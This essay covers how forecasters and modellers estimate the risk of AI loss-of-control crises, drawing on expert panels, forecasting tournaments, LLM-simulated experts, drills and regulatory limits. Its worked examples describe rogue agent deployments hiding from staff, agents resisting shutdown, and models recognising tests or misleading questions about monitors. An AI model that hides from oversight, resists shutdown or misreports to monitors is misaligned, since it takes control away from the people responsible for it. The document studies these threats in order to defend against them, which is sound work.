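Organisers usually begin by breaking a broad question into parts. Few people could say how likely a rogue deployment is to become a crisis, but a security specialist could better estimate how often staff would overlook one for a week, or how likely agents are to find a working password in that time.

Breaking the question into parts also shows where experts disagree. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), participants ranked the same scenarios differently largely because they disagreed about how persuasive an AI system would be.

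A more detailed model is not always better. Murray and colleagues, whose six-step method depends heavily on experts, point out that an expert judging a whole stage of an attack can allow for routes that a detailed list would omit. If the steps are very narrow, experts may also imagine a different mechanism for each one, so their combined estimates may not describe any possible sequence of events.

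The best-known procedure for collecting the estimates is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

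Murray and colleagues use a faster variant with one discussion between two rounds of estimates. They ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between those two. Even so, a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

They also tested whether one of their reviewers was paying attention. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about cyberattacks, which have a long record. A false probability for the last step of the five-step chain would be much harder to spot, because nobody knows the true one.

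### Weighting experts by their performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to give more influence to experts with better judgement. Experts first answer test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a middle value and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true answer. Over 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges.

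If exactly two of an expert's answers fall outside the ranges, one on each side, and the rest split evenly around the middle values, the expert gets the highest possible calibration score, 1. An expert with eight answers outside the ranges, four on each side, scores about 0.006, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance.

Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so experts can't score well by giving uselessly wide ones. Even if the second expert's narrowness score were twice the first's, the first would have about 80 times as much weight.

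Climate scientists have used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels by 2300. The method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. For loss of control, organisers could use test questions about how long particular companies took to discover past incidents, or how often agents broke a rule in an unpublished experiment. Good answers would show that an expert understood today's agents and knew the limits of that understanding.

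They would be much weaker evidence that the expert could judge whether agents would survive an organised attempt to remove them. The agents' survival depends on future capabilities and on decisions that no government has yet had to make. Overconfidence probably carries over from one kind of question to the other, so the method could still identify people whose ranges are far too narrow.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

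The largest attempt to compare forecasters on such questions ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts on AI and other threats.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

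The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar and the institute give these median forecasts of the probability of such a catastrophe by each date.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The specialists' estimate for 2100 was almost six times as high. Neither estimate is a forecast of loss of control, because both exclude a permanent rogue deployment that killed few people.

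Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This may not mean that the lower estimates are more accurate, because superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion changed participants' forecasts very little. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little danger of being proved wrong. As support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

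There may also have been more ordinary reasons. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complicated arguments. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

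The same discussion reports that, in a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when respondents were asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, which seems likely, but the tournament did not test this. Anyone asking for estimates of very small probabilities should probably ask for both odds and percentages.

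The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years,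 at 40% and 30%, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

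Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. This is some reason to prefer the experts' forecasts on AI. However, the fast pace of AI progress may explain all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other assuming existing trends would continue. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to use panels.

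The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also reports almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. Giving more weight to the most accurate short-range forecasters, much as Cooke's method does, would therefore have helped little in deciding which estimate for 2100 to believe.

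### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and ran them through a Delphi process with another copy as mediator.

The first test used numbers that could be checked, the success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. The panel of simulated experts saw the results of other agents and had to estimate a missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, much better than guessing the average. But the ranges the experts gave were too narrow to rely on. They contained the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

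Lorenz and Fritz then used AI panels to repeat earlier studies that had relied on human experts. In one of those studies, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals with AI help were to develop malware successfully, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the human panels by 5 points. This agreement is weak evidence that GPT-5.1's panel was accurate, because the human panels disagreed so much that at least one of them must have been far from the true value.

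The simulated experts agreed with humans less closely when they had to extrapolate beyond familiar conditions. One model's median estimate of the ice sheets' effect on sea level in 2300 under high warming was 2.6 times the other's. Estimating the last steps of a loss-of-control crisis would require even more extrapolation.

Simulated panels are also less diverse than they look. Simulated experts with different backgrounds on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points at first and 0.5 after discussion. Those with the same background on different models still differed by 4.4 points after discussion. The answers of five simulated experts on one model are therefore not fully independent.

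In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues found a similar lack of variety when they used simulated experts in a ransomware model. The simulated experts' average probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones, but unlike the human answers, theirs sometimes implied that a more capable AI system would create less risk.

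Simulated panels are inexpensive, so they are useful for checking questions before people see them. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, most of their simulated experts misread a question about ransom payments. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median.

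Loss of control raises a further problem because an AI model simulating an expert might have to estimate how likely a monitor is to catch agents built on the same model. It could overlook the same weaknesses as the monitor and the agents, and it might give a misleading answer if it recognised the purpose of the question. Jackson and colleagues call this circularity. They think simulated experts can still be used, but recommend combining them with human oversight and checks against outside evidence.

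### What the 2026 workshop found

Jackson and colleagues organised a workshop where 22 experts found serious faults in all three kinds of data they considered. Benchmarks can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to encounter harmful use of that ability. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Incident reports often leave out what the AI contributed, and sources can give very different figures for the damage.

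Expert judgement cannot fully replace missing data, because experts who have no data to calibrate on struggle to give informed answers. Few people also know both AI and the relevant field.

Cybersecurity modellers can divide an attack into standard steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control. Two teams may therefore divide the same scenario so differently that nobody can compare their estimates step by step.

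Participants did not find a way to validate a complete model of a catastrophe that has never happened. They thought it more practical for modellers to record every assumption with its evidence and their confidence in it, so that others could tell when it had gone out of date. For the five-step chain, a modeller might record the assumption that agents cannot move a model's weights without raising an alarm, and cite a test of a particular model last March as evidence. When a new model was released, someone would repeat the test.

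Participants broadly agreed that new evidence of this kind should trigger updates, but not on how often to make them. Developers release models so frequently that a strict rule could require almost continuous revision, and participants already worried that the work had too few people and too little money.

They also disagreed about how much detail a model needs, whether simulated experts are valid, and whether superforecasters can answer highly technical questions. The tournament supports using superforecasters alongside specialists, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall. It does not support using superforecasters alone for questions about AI.

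### Testing a model without waiting for a crisis

Experiments can check some individual steps. To test step 2 of the chain, a company's engineers could secretly start a harmless but unauthorised program on spare machines and see whether other staff found it within a week. If staff missed 5 of 20 such programs, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 25%, although the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 49%. A model that assumed 2% would need correction.

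Such a drill would not show how well staff would perform against agents that were trying to hide. Testing each step separately would also not reveal a common cause that makes several steps fail together, so some drills should run through several steps in a row.

Modellers can also forecast incidents and score the forecasts against what happens. Suppose one model gives a 10% chance each month of a publicly reported case in which an agent enters another company's systems, and a second model gives 30%. Such cases then occur in 7 of the next 24 months. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a month with a case and 0 for a month without one. Lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.243 and the second 0.207.

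The second model has done better, but modellers should also compare it with a simple continuation of the past trend, which individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat. Modellers would need to decide in advance which reports to count, because disclosure rules may change. Even perfect forecasts of incidents would not test the escalation probability.

Another test is to have separate teams model the same problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on which safeguard works best can be more useful than agreement on the size of the risk. If three models estimate annual damage at $1 million, $50 million and $2 billion, but the same safeguard works best in all three, a company has a reason to choose it.

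Agreement between the teams' models means little unless the teams are independent. Models that use the same expert survey, or that all leave out cooperation between agents, may agree because they share a mistake. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with a better track record. Models of loss-of-control crises have no track record because no crisis has been observed, so modellers have to weight them equally or rely on judgement.

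Sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In a simple chain of probabilities, doubling the probability of any step doubles the result, so the most important input is usually the one with the widest range of plausible values. Suppose drills give a 0.2 to 0.4 chance of missing a rogue deployment, while experts' estimates for the final step range from 0.001 to 0.3. The first range changes the result by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 300, so better drills would do very little to narrow the forecast.

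This analysis can test only the inputs in the model, so varying them will not reveal an important route to a crisis that the modeller has left out.

### Choosing safeguards when the models disagree

A decision-maker may not need to know which model is right. The table below uses invented numbers to compare three measures that cost the same. Each figure is the reduction in the chance of a crisis according to one kind of model.

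| Measure | Branching process | Population threshold | Confrontation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect rogue agents sooner | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Keep agents in small, separate groups | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Shut agents down on weak evidence | 60% | 60% | −20% |

Early shutdown looks best in the branching process, but it increases the risk in the confrontation game because a greater threat of shutdown gives an AI system more reason to resist. Earlier detection is best in only one of the three models but works reasonably well in all of them. It is never more than 30 points worse than the best measure, while each of the others can be 50 points worse.

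A cautious company might sensibly choose detection for this reason. But that choice depends on which models are included, and adding a fourth could change it. A company with strong evidence for a population threshold would also give up a lot by not acting on that evidence.

It also helps to work out what value of a parameter would change the decision. Suppose a crisis would cost $100 billion and an emergency shutdown system would halve the annual chance of one. If the system costs $10 million a year, it is worth buying whenever the annual chance of a crisis without it is above 1 in 5,000. Two analysts who put that chance at 1% and 10% would therefore both conclude that the system is worth buying.

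If the system costs $1 billion a year, the threshold rises to 2%, and the analysts' disagreement affects whether to buy it. A company that considers both estimates equally likely should still buy the system, since its average expected benefit is $2.75 billion. But a study that could reliably show which analyst was right would be worth up to $250 million for the first year, because it would have a 50% chance of preventing a net loss of $500 million.

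People who disagree about the risk may agree on what to do. One sceptic in the institute's 2023 project saw no reason to change the policy response if the chance that 60% of humanity would die were 25% rather than 1%. In the earlier tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of any additional money for reducing existential risks, although their forecasts differed widely.

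### Should regulators set numerical limits?

Aviation regulators already set limits of this kind. American rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues suggest that AI developers could model their risks, independent experts could audit the models, and regulators could compare the results with limits chosen in advance.

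A number also makes a claim easier to disprove. As Murray and colleagues point out, a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is harder to contradict than a forecast that it will rise tenfold. Officials can also use numbers to compare AI with other dangers and to see whether a safeguard is large enough for the problem.

The main objection is that a precise figure can hide how little anyone knows. Suppose a regulator allows an annual crisis risk of 1 in 10,000, and a developer's central estimate is 1 in 50,000. The developer appears to pass, but if the plausible range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 500, the true risk could be 20 times the limit. The developer would also have a strong incentive to choose favourable inputs. Touzet and colleagues, who support quantification, warn that people tend to give too much weight to figures that look exact.

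Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model covering only some of the ways a crisis could happen gives a lower bound on the risk, but showing that the risk is within a safety limit requires an upper bound. A company can use such a model to compare safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe enough to release.

For now, numerical limits make more sense for quantities that companies can measure. A regulator could require staff to find at least 95% of the unauthorised programs in drills, or to isolate an agent within ten minutes of an alert. An inspector could check whether a company had met these limits, although meeting them would not prove that a crisis was unlikely.

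Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. An AI regulator might similarly forbid any arrangement in which agents can alter the logs of their own actions, regardless of a risk model's estimates. Developers would find it much harder to guarantee how the AI model itself will behave, because they train it instead of designing each part. The firmest rules would therefore have to cover the permissions, networks and off-switches around it.
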